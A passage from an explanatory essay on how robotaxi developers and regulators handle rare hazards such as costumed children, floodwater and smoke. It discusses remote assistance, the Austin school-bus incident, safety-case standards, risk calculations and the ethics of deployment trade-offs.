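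In these experiments, however, the large model had written all its descriptions in advance, so the results show how much a good description helps when it is available immediately. On the road, the car has to send images to the cloud and wait for the text to come back, and at 40 mph it travels 18 metres every second. A description that was right when the camera took the picture, such as "child standing at the kerb", can be wrong by the time the planner uses it.

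Running the model on board reduces the delay. Alpamayo-R1, a model that the chipmaker Nvidia published in 2025, writes a short piece of reasoning before it chooses a path, and its developers reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, or about one camera frame. Waymo's view that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control may therefore apply more to large models and long descriptions than to small models built for the purpose. However, smaller models may be worse at recognising costumes.

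Even a slow model is useful for hazards that the car can detect early. A car that detects smoke or flashing lights 200 metres ahead at 40 mph has about 11 seconds before it gets there, which is enough time for the model to describe the scene and even for a second look. There isn't enough time when a child steps out from behind an SUV. The model can also produce a fluent but wrong description, such as calling the child a stack of boxes put out for recycling, which could lead the planner to drive on.

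### Slowing down and asking a person

Koopman recalls driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog along. He had not recognised the hazard when he slowed down, but slowing gave him time to work it out.

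A robotaxi can slow down for something unfamiliar more easily than it can work out what it is facing, and companies use remote staff for much of the second task. Drawing on press reports, Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that Cruise's staff helped cars find a route or identify an object, that Zoox's can give guidance on a path, and that Waymo's appear to help decide what colour a traffic light is. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, operators at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide can drive the car remotely, which Waymo's and Zoox's staff do not do.

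People disagree about how to describe this work. Changing Lanes compares Waymo's helpers to air traffic controllers, because they supply context and the car decides whether to act on it. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, agrees that they don't steer the car remotely, but says they do part of the driving when they decide whether a light is red or whether a car may pass a school bus. His description is more useful for validation, because if a helper's wrong answer can cause a crash, the validator has to count the helper's errors along with the software's.

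Koopman sets four conditions for this arrangement to be safe.

A self-driving car has to detect when it needs help. Overconfidence is the obstacle, because a car that labels a child dressed in boxes with high confidence as a bin will not request help.

**The helper has to understand the scene.** A live picture may not be enough. If a pedestrian is lying on the ground, the helper needs to know whether the car hit them or they tripped, and whether anything is under the tyres. The car may also have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The helper may therefore need to replay the minutes before the request for help.

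**The helper needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer. At 25 mph, a car covers more than 100 metres in ten seconds, so in practice it has to slow down or stop before it asks for help. For other safety reasons, a company may also forbid its staff to move a car remotely.

**The helper must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car usually cannot catch them.** If the car asks for help because it cannot tell whether a light is red, it has no good way of noticing a wrong answer. Koopman calls for helpers to be trained, qualified and monitored.

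A company could check the last condition with the same bound as before by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the helpers' normal work. 3,000 correct answers in a row would show an error rate below about one in a thousand. Even at that rate, a fleet that sent 1,000 safety-critical questions a day would get about one wrong answer daily.

Outsiders have little information about how companies use remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about theirs. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) writes that the companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene, and that their standards for staff qualifications and connection delays vary. He adds that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

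Koopman's claim that every incident in the news amounts to a failure of one of his four conditions is too broad, because remote assistance can help only where the car can safely wait for an answer. When a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, there was no time to ask anyone, and even perfect remote assistance would not have prevented the collision. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 afterwards and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

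### "No" in Austin

The Austin school-bus case is a good test of the four conditions because the car was already waiting. The NTSB reconstructed it from video in a preliminary report. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

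An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another driver overtook it and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The driver behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

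The car met the first condition: it stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help. A stricter validator might say that it should not have needed help, since a school bus with flashing lights and stop arms in clear daylight is about as easy to recognise as a school bus can be. The car also had enough time, because it was stationary and waiting for the bus to leave would have caused little delay.

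The failure came under one of the other two conditions, but the preliminary report does not settle which. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or may have seen it well and made a mistake. Four drivers had just gone past, which may have made it look as if the signals were off. The question also combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "no" was the correct answer if either was false. Two separate questions would have made a mistake easier to notice.

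Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, labels this an incident triggered by the remote assistant. That is accurate, but a single wrong word could trigger it only because of how the car used the answer. If the car really weighs the advice it receives, as Changing Lanes describes, its own evidence should count. Suppose helpers answer correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are on. If the car's sensors put the chance of active signals at 50%, a "No" reduces it to 1%. If the sensors put it at 95%, the chance after a "No" is

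(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

A car should not pass a bus that is loading children if there is a 16% chance that the bus's signals are on, so in that case it should have stayed where it was or asked a second person. Waymo has not said what its car's own estimate was. Two helpers who each err once in a hundred times would both be wrong once in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they would often make the same mistake if both saw the same unclear picture.

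A car that waits unnecessarily loses perhaps a minute, while one that passes wrongly may kill a child. This difference is a reason for a default in which one "Yes" keeps the car stopped but a single "No" does not release it.

### Floodwater and smoke

Two recalls in 2026 concerned hazards other than solid objects on the road. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was injured.

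Class-agnostic obstacle detection offers little protection against floodwater, because nothing rises above the road surface. From the car, ten centimetres of water can also look much like a metre. This car did detect the hazard, but it slowed down and kept going. Slowing down suits many unfamiliar situations, but driving slowly into deep water is no safer than driving into it at normal speed. The filing doesn't mention the car asking a remote helper, although the car could have stopped at the edge and waited for an answer.

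On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo described the restriction as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. The restriction narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. This is a sound response to a hazard that a car handles badly, but it only works if the company can predict where the water will be. Another Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

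Smoke caused a different failure on 20 June, when an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox met heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene where nobody had yet put out cones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it in reverse, and firefighters then closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

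According to the filing, the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, but the filing gives no reason. It may be because developers try to avoid phantom braking. Dense smoke reflects some of the laser light, but so do exhaust fumes and steam from a manhole, and a car that braked for every such cloud would be undriveable. Developers therefore filter out reflections that look like vapour, and such a filter could also remove reflections from a fire's smoke.

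Remote assistance got the Zoox car out of the scene but did not stop it from entering, because the car had not recognised anything that would make it request help. Zoox first strengthened its measures to keep cars away from fires and then, on 15 July, released new software to all 105 affected cars. It said it had found no similar event in its records. The problem extended beyond Zoox. In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

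### When many cars need help at once

Stopping can also create a hazard. When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car blocked an intersection, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Another stood disabled in a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget describes one that stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused its service in the area at about 11 a.m. Unlike the car in San Antonio, these cars did not drive into deep water, but other traffic had to get round them, and a fire engine might have had to as well.

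Waymo had also paused its San Francisco service in December 2025, when a power cut left its cars blocking streets. In both cases one cause affected many cars at once, which strains a system with a limited number of helpers. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight helpers will be busy. If a storm makes each car ask every five minutes, and each answer takes two minutes because the scenes are harder, the company needs 400 helpers. With fewer, cars wait in the road and helpers work under pressure when their answers matter most.

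Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes that they have not yet experienced. Since the companies do not publish how often their cars request help, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies have enough staff. Halloween's date is known in advance, so a company can put more helpers on duty that evening, show them pictures of children in boxes and inflatable suits beforehand, and lower the threshold at which its cars slow down, accepting more false alarms for a few hours.

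## Writing the safety case for cases nobody has seen

A safety case for a robotaxi has to cover both costumes that engineers have tested, such as painted cardboard boxes, and costumes that nobody has thought of. Test results can support the case for the tested costumes, but for the rest engineers have to argue indirectly, for example from how thoroughly they searched for failures or how quickly they would notice and correct a new one. The standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600 describe how to build such an argument.

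### The four areas of ISO 21448

A car may label a child as a bin even when none of its parts is broken. ISO 26262, an older car safety standard, addresses harm from malfunctions, so it gives little help with such a mistake. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), ISO 21448 covers what it calls functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification, or sensors and software that are not good enough at their task. A costume that exposes such a weakness is a "triggering condition".

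For costumes, the standard's four areas look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A costume that the car detects in tests | A costume that the car sometimes labels as a bin in tests |
| Unknown | An untried costume that the car would detect | An untried costume that the car would miss |

Engineers start from a dangerous behaviour, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and look for weaknesses and triggering conditions that could cause it. They then improve the car or restrict where it drives, and test it again on the known scenarios. They search for unknown scenarios by driving on roads and running exploratory simulations. Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row of the table to the top, and a successful fix then moves it from right to left.

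Some improvements shrink the unknown hazardous area without anyone discovering the specific cases they fix. Class-agnostic obstacle detection, for example, may make the car stop for costumes that nobody has tested. Engineers cannot count these costumes, so they have to estimate the remaining risk from samples, such as costumes held out of training, or with the Good-Turing method, which estimates the probability of meeting a kind of case not yet seen.

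ISO 21448 allows developers to keep improving the car after release, but Koopman and Widen object that the standard still assumes developers will have removed all unreasonable risk by the time of release. That may not be possible if hazards are heavy-tailed.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a US standard written for autonomous vehicles, makes more allowance for developers being wrong at release. It requires a safety case but lets developers define acceptable risk if they justify their definition. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Carmakers usually check each hazard separately. The 50,000 rare hazards in the earlier example would each pass such a check, although together they caused most of the injuries.

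After release, developers have to track safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If a company claims that its cars miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, the indicator could be the miss rate that human reviewers find in a sample of recordings. A result above the threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

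Lagging indicators measure outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators measure warning signs such as near misses. The European Commission tested some leading indicators on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A random crash would rank as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time when judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time when judged by time to collision. Such indicators are useful for common dangers but, like the log searches described earlier, they miss any child the car did not detect.

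### Responding before someone is hurt

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, doubt that anyone can ever show they have found every edge case. They describe an argument that relies instead on the company watching its fleet closely for unusual situations and responding to near misses and minor incidents before a similar case causes serious harm.

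Suppose a fleet mishandles a new kind of costume 36 times a year, or about once every ten days, and one such encounter in 20 injures someone. Without a correction, the expected number of injuries is 1.8 a year. If the company notices the first encounter and corrects the cars within five days, it should expect an average of 0.5 more encounters before the correction. That reduces the expected number of injuries to 0.075 (1.5 / 20).

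This depends on noticing harmless encounters. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that failures with minor consequences tend to go unreported, because reporting takes effort and the system seems safe. If the company notices only one in five harmless encounters, it will notice its first after about four on average, and the expected number of injuries triples to 0.23.

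The argument is weakest when many cars meet the same case at once. If all 36 encounters happen within four hours on Halloween, a correction five days later is too late to prevent any injuries, and the expected number is 1.8 again. Koopman, Kane and Black's examples include unfamiliar-looking pedestrians at Halloween and Mardi Gras, extreme weather, clock changes and coordinated attacks on a security flaw.

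A company can restrict its fleet much faster than it can correct the software. If it could park its cars within an hour of the first encounter, it should expect about ten encounters and 0.5 injuries. That is much lower than 1.8 injuries, but still nearly seven times the number expected when the encounters were spread over the year.

A heavy tail also weakens the argument, because few surprises repeat. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly every surprise in the log was the first of its kind. Even correcting each one instantly would prevent few later surprises unless the corrections also covered kinds that had not yet occurred.

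### A safety argument for costumed pedestrians

A short safety argument for costumed pedestrians could combine a claim about detection with a claim about response. The figures here are invented.

| | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lidar and cameras both miss at most 1% of the kinds of costume worn in the service area | After the first mishandled costume, the company restricts the fleet within an hour |
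| Evidence | On 30 kinds held out of training, neither sensor missed any, and the two work independently | Staff met the limit in unannounced evening drills |
| Doubt that would defeat it | Some costumes may defeat both sensors | Staff may not notice the first encounter, or many cars may meet the costume within that hour |
| Indicator | Of the costumed people the lidar missed, the share the cameras also missed | Time from the first mishandled encounter to the restriction, and the number of encounters in between |

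If each sensor misses none of the 30 kinds tested, the bound used for crash records still allows it to miss up to 10% of all kinds. If the misses are independent, at most 1% of kinds will be missed by both sensors (10% × 10%). If they tend to coincide, the figure could be as high as 10%. Both sensors might miss a black cape at night, for example, because it reflects little light to either. So the 1% depends almost entirely on the misses being independent, which the 30 tests cannot establish.

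The detection indicator tests that assumption. Reviewers watch a sample of recordings without relying on the car's labels, find the costumed people the lidar missed, and check whether the cameras missed them too. If the claim is right, the cameras should have missed about one in ten of these people at most. If the cameras missed four of the first ten, the company should withdraw the claim, because a result at least that bad would have about a 1% chance of occurring if the claim were right.

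An auditor should ask whether the engineers got a perfect score on 30 kinds by fixing the software and rerunning the same tests until it passed. If so, the only bugs certain to be gone are those the tests can find, a problem Koopman, Kane and Black call the "pesticide paradox".

The engineers also have to count failures. To support a limit of 10%, they need to test about 30 kinds if there are no failures, 47 if there is one, or 63 if there are two. These numbers follow from the proportions that Koopman, Kane and Black give for test miles. As with crash records, a change to the software resets the count unless the engineers have separate evidence that the earlier results still hold. Without this rule, they could dismiss any failure by saying that they had fixed it.

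The auditor can test the response claim by staging an encounter without warning the staff. The auditor can also check whether the proposed indicators would have revealed past failures, such as Waymo's cars still passing school buses after a correction.

### Kodiak's risk calculation

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, includes a probabilistic risk assessment in its safety case. This description is the company's own, from Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*. For each type of scenario, Kodiak estimates the three factors in the earlier formula for total risk: how often its vehicle encounters the scenario, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe the collision would be. Kodiak compares the results with those of human drivers in similar conditions and uses them to decide what to work on next.

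The method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and updates them as evidence arrives. Smith says that missing evidence counts against the vehicle. Suppose the engineers at first treat every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for an untested costume. The expected failure rate is then 50%, and after 30 successful tests it falls to about 3%. If they instead start with the confidence that 1,000 earlier successes would have given them, the expected rate after the same 30 tests is about 0.1%. An auditor therefore needs to see the starting assumptions as well as the results, and Smith gives neither for Kodiak's assessment.

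The calculation helps readers see which scenarios matter most, and the argument in the table helps them understand why someone might doubt the numbers. A calculated total, like a simulation, leaves out any scenario that nobody entered.

Kodiak tries to find missing scenarios with a simulation tool called BreakPoint, which adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software and searches for those that lead to a collision. Smith says BreakPoint found that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. It took minutes to find a problem that Kodiak estimates would occur once in tens of thousands of miles.

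This approach could help with unknown costumes because engineers don't have to imagine them. They can make the simulated perception system lose track of a child for a second and see whether the car still stops in time. However, the simulation does not show how often real costumes would cause this, and Kodiak still needs that figure for its assessment.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen think the standards' definitions of safety are part of the problem. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards, and in practice developers identify those hazards and reduce the risk from each. This approach suits a system that has a known environment or a human driver who can deal with the unexpected. A robotaxi has neither, and it also has to recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for.

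They propose calling a system acceptably safe when it meets a set of safety constraints throughout its life. A low enough total risk would usually be one constraint. Others could forbid certain behaviour or limit the risk to particular groups. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, and some people would reasonably refuse to call those cars safe.

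Koopman and Widen's proposal also counts harm that a car causes without hitting anyone. For example, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay a rescue. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen would also remove the words "in a given environment" from UL 4600's definition of a safety case, so that developers cannot limit the case to conditions they have already described.

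The proposal is right that a list of hazards will be incomplete, but a list of constraints can be incomplete too. The constraint "Do not hit a person, whatever they are wearing" covers every costume, yet the evidence that a car meets it still comes from the costumes somebody tried. The proposal helps with unknown cases mainly by including monitoring and correction after release in its definition of safety engineering.

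### Which rules require a safety case

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, as in Europe and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it binds a country only once that country writes it into national law.

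Under both the UN Regulation and the GTR, manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They also need a safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a documented safety case that the relevant authority can review. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

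Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries in the treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect. An official told AFP that he expected this in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Some details that matter for rare cases are still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The plan would address cases that many cars meet at once. The engineering body SAE proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That is sensible for minor faults, but for costumes the analysis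 should cover Halloween separately from the annual average.

The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposed in *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator, including an argument that their evidence is complete enough.

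The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. In July 2026 NHTSA accelerated work on what would be the first national performance standards for automated vehicles, with a three-year, $5 million research consortium, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The planned first step in the rulemaking is an advance notice that asks for public comment, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

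NHTSA plans to identify driving skills that it can check with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, according to an abstract published by the Office of Management and Budget. Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. Such tests could catch cars that fail on ordinary pedestrians or school buses, which would be an improvement. They are less suited to unknown cases, because a repeatable test has to specify what the dummy wears, and manufacturers can train on any costume in a published test.

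An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA suggests that manufacturers identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules may not work, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when its confidence drops. This would test the car's response to uncertainty, but an overconfident car could still pass if it recognised everything in the demonstration.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is considering including a chapter on safety cases. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has withdrawn an earlier proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Such a mandate would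 not necessarily require companies to show anyone their argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

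## Judging the claim that a case is too rare to matter

Suppose a robotaxi sometimes labels a child in painted cardboard boxes as a bin, and someone at the company says the case is too rare to matter. The speaker may mean only that the engineers should fix something else first. A manager may mean that the company should launch in a new city without waiting for the fix, and a lawyer may mean, after a death, that nobody is to blame. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. For example, the engineers could be right to work on school buses first in March, even if the company would be wrong to run its cars as usual on Halloween.

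### Too rare to fix first

The claim that a case is too rare to matter is often correct, because engineers' time is limited and a month spent on costumes can't be spent on school buses. But it assumes that the same work would prevent more harm elsewhere, and that the company can tolerate the costume problem in the meantime.

Rarity alone does not show where work would prevent the most harm. In the notation used earlier, a kind of event with rate λ, failure probability p and average harm s adds λ · p · s to the risk per mile. If a fix lowers p by Δp and takes *c* months of work, engineers can rank it by

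λ · Δp · s / c

Suppose better lane changes near roadworks would prevent 0.4 injuries a year and take one engineer 20 months, while better detection of pedestrians in costumes would prevent 0.1 injuries a year and take two months. The costume fix would prevent 0.05 yearly injuries per month of work, compared with 0.02 for the roadworks fix, so the engineer should start with the costumes.

The ranking also depends on how narrowly someone describes the problem. "Children dressed in boxes" will be near the bottom of any list, but "people whose legs the car cannot detect" may be near the top, because it includes wheelchair users, people in long coats and children in ghost sheets. If one fix would help all of them, the broader description is the right one to rank.

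The rates are often guesses. If engineers search ten million miles of logs and find no child in boxes, the bound used for crash records still allows a rate as high as one such encounter every 3.3 million miles, or about 62 a year for a fleet of Waymo's size. Ranking cases by their upper bounds wouldn't help much, because a search that finds neither a child in boxes nor an escaped elephant gives the same bound for both. Engineers need outside evidence to judge which is more common. There is plenty for costumes, including surveys of how many families go out on Halloween and decades of records of pedestrian deaths.

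Koopman argues that any encounter with an edge case needs both an operational response and feedback to the engineers. A company can reasonably delay a fix for costumed pedestrians if it already slows its cars on Halloween evening and has people check the recordings for missed pedestrians. If it does neither, the delay can easily become permanent.

### Too rare to delay deployment

The argument for launching without the fix has four premises:

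1. The cars cause less harm than the drivers they would replace, even with the fault.
2. Their trips would in fact replace trips by those drivers.
3. Waiting for the fix would cost more lives than it would save.
4. No narrower measure, such as parking the cars for one evening, would remove most of the risk.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting. In one scenario, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Introducing the cars early saved more lives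 in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, makes the moral case in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026). Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 made the news. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that the deaths on the day of the power cut were not news. He blames a double standard, arguing that most drivers believe they are better than average and so compare the machine with an imaginary driver.

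Koopman grants that human drivers meet edge cases too. Learners don't need to have seen a child dressed as a robot before they can get a licence. If we let 17-year-olds drive on the assumption that they will cope with unfamiliar situations, it seems inconsistent to demand proof that a safer automated driver can handle every costume.

These are good arguments against demanding near-perfection, but they apply less to a short delay to fix a known fault. Kalra and Groves compare launches 20 years apart. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early introduction saves thousands of lives over the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, when the cars are common, and a company that delays its launch in one city by three months will hardly change when they become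 common.

Slotkin's figure of 115 deaths a day also reflects what self-driving cars could eventually prevent, not the harm from holding back one fleet. Waymo's cars drive about 570,000 miles a day. Human drivers covering that distance would kill about 0.007 people a day at the national rate, or one person every five months. If Waymo's cars prevent 80% of those deaths, parking the whole fleet for three months would lead to about half an additional death, on average, and a larger number of injuries. That harm is real, and under the first premise even a short delay causes some, but a single child's death would outweigh it.

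The model also assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. This is reasonable for common mistakes, but if surprises are heavy-tailed, extra driving removes them only slowly. Kalra thought the right policy was probably somewhere between launching cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. She warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, and says that neither he nor the companies he worked for had any influence on the peer-reviewed report.

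The first two premises also need checking for each company. Since Waymo is the only operator whose crash rate IIHS could calculate, outsiders cannot confirm the first premise for the others. Crash rates also leave out some harm. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives the example of cars that block bike lanes or emergency responders. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may attract passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than human-driven cars. Those passengers' trips could then become more dangerous even if robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

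A shared fault also makes the comparison with human drivers less reassuring. Suppose a popular film leads to 100 encounters with children in the same costume on one evening. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of missing the child, we would expect one failure, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. If instead there is a 1% chance that the fleet's software misses this costume every time, we would still expect one failure, but there is a 1% chance of 100 failures. The November incident on Highway 101, in which three cars entered the same construction zone, illustrates the pattern on a small scale (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

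Defenders of the fleet can reply that one software update may correct every car, whereas human drivers will keep missing 1% of such children every year. Over a decade this may well favour the fleet, but the update comes too late to help the children the cars miss that evening.

### When total deaths fall but one group's rise

Positive risk balance requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission that proposed this criterion alongside other limits, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics. They write that the industry usually singles out the risk balance.

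Whether a self-driving car is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives the US rate for 2019 as about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but the rate was 0.51 in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina. A car with a rate of 0.8 would therefore be safer than the average in South Carolina but more dangerous than the average in Massachusetts. The human average also includes drunk drivers, who were involved in 28% of fatal crashes.

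In a hypothetical region, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and an automated fleet could replace all those drivers. The fleet would cause ten extra deaths among children on foot, all on Halloween evening, because the cars fail to detect children in some costumes.

| Road users | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in vehicles | 760 | 345 |
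| Children in vehicles | 40 | 15 |
| Adults on foot | 190 | 120 |
| Children on foot | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Under **positive risk balance**, the fleet is acceptable because it leads to 510 fewer deaths across three of the groups and ten more in the fourth. Anyone who rejects the fleet has to explain to 510 families why their relatives should die to prevent ten other deaths.

Under the rule that **no group may be made worse off**, the fleet is unacceptable because twice as many child pedestrians die. The reasoning is that a child on the pavement did not choose this risk, and safer journeys for other people do not compensate her. But the verdict depends on how people are grouped. Deaths among children as a whole fall from 50 to 35, so a child who often rides in cars is probably safer with the fleet, while one who always walks is in more danger. Whoever applies the rule should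 therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and allow for chance in small groups. If a group's expected deaths halve from two a year to one, there is still about an 18% chance that the yearly count will rise.

The duty of **reasonable care** concerns what the company did about the particular danger that killed the child, so the 500 lives saved elsewhere do not settle whether the company met it. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients can still be negligent with the next one. If the company knew or should have known about the costume problem, running the fleet as usual on Halloween would be hard to defend, because an easy precaution was available. Leaving the driving to humans for four hours that evening would have prevented the ten extra deaths. Losing the safer cars for those hours would have led to about 0.2 deaths among everyone else (510 × 4 / 8,760), or about one if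 the evening is five times as dangerous as average.

With the restriction, the fleet also satisfies the no-group-worse-off rule, and total deaths fall to about 490. Much of the conflict between the three standards came from treating the launch as all or nothing. The main weakness of the positive risk balance standard in practice is that it does not require the restriction, since the fleet passes with or without it.

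Koopman's talk lists several rival safety criteria. One, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a company to reduce each identified risk unless the cost is extreme. ALARP would require the Halloween restriction. Another, minimum endogenous mortality, limits how much a new system may add to people's overall risk of death. If the region has two million children, ten extra deaths add five in a million to the average child's yearly risk, which might be small enough to pass.

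According to a student's notes on the talk, Koopman said that automated cars need to be 100 times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty about their performance and another factor of ten for risk that shifts from one group to another. Margins make sense for both reasons, but a 100-fold margin is too large to check on the road. It would mean one death per nine billion miles, and a fleet driving at Waymo's present pace would need about 130 years without a death to demonstrate that rate. Limits on the risk to the groups most likely to be made worse off would address the second concern more directly.

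Evidence that real fleets shift risk in this way is limited. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department had reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They add that the district is one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls, so more incidents would be likely there even if the cars drove equally well everywhere.

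Road workers are a clearer example. California banned Waymo from freeways because of the danger to them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Alongside the ban, Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports Waymo's figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but an average over all road users doesn't rule out a higher risk to people working behind cones. A freeway ban also has a larger downside than a Halloween restriction, because it sends freeway passengers back to human drivers all year.

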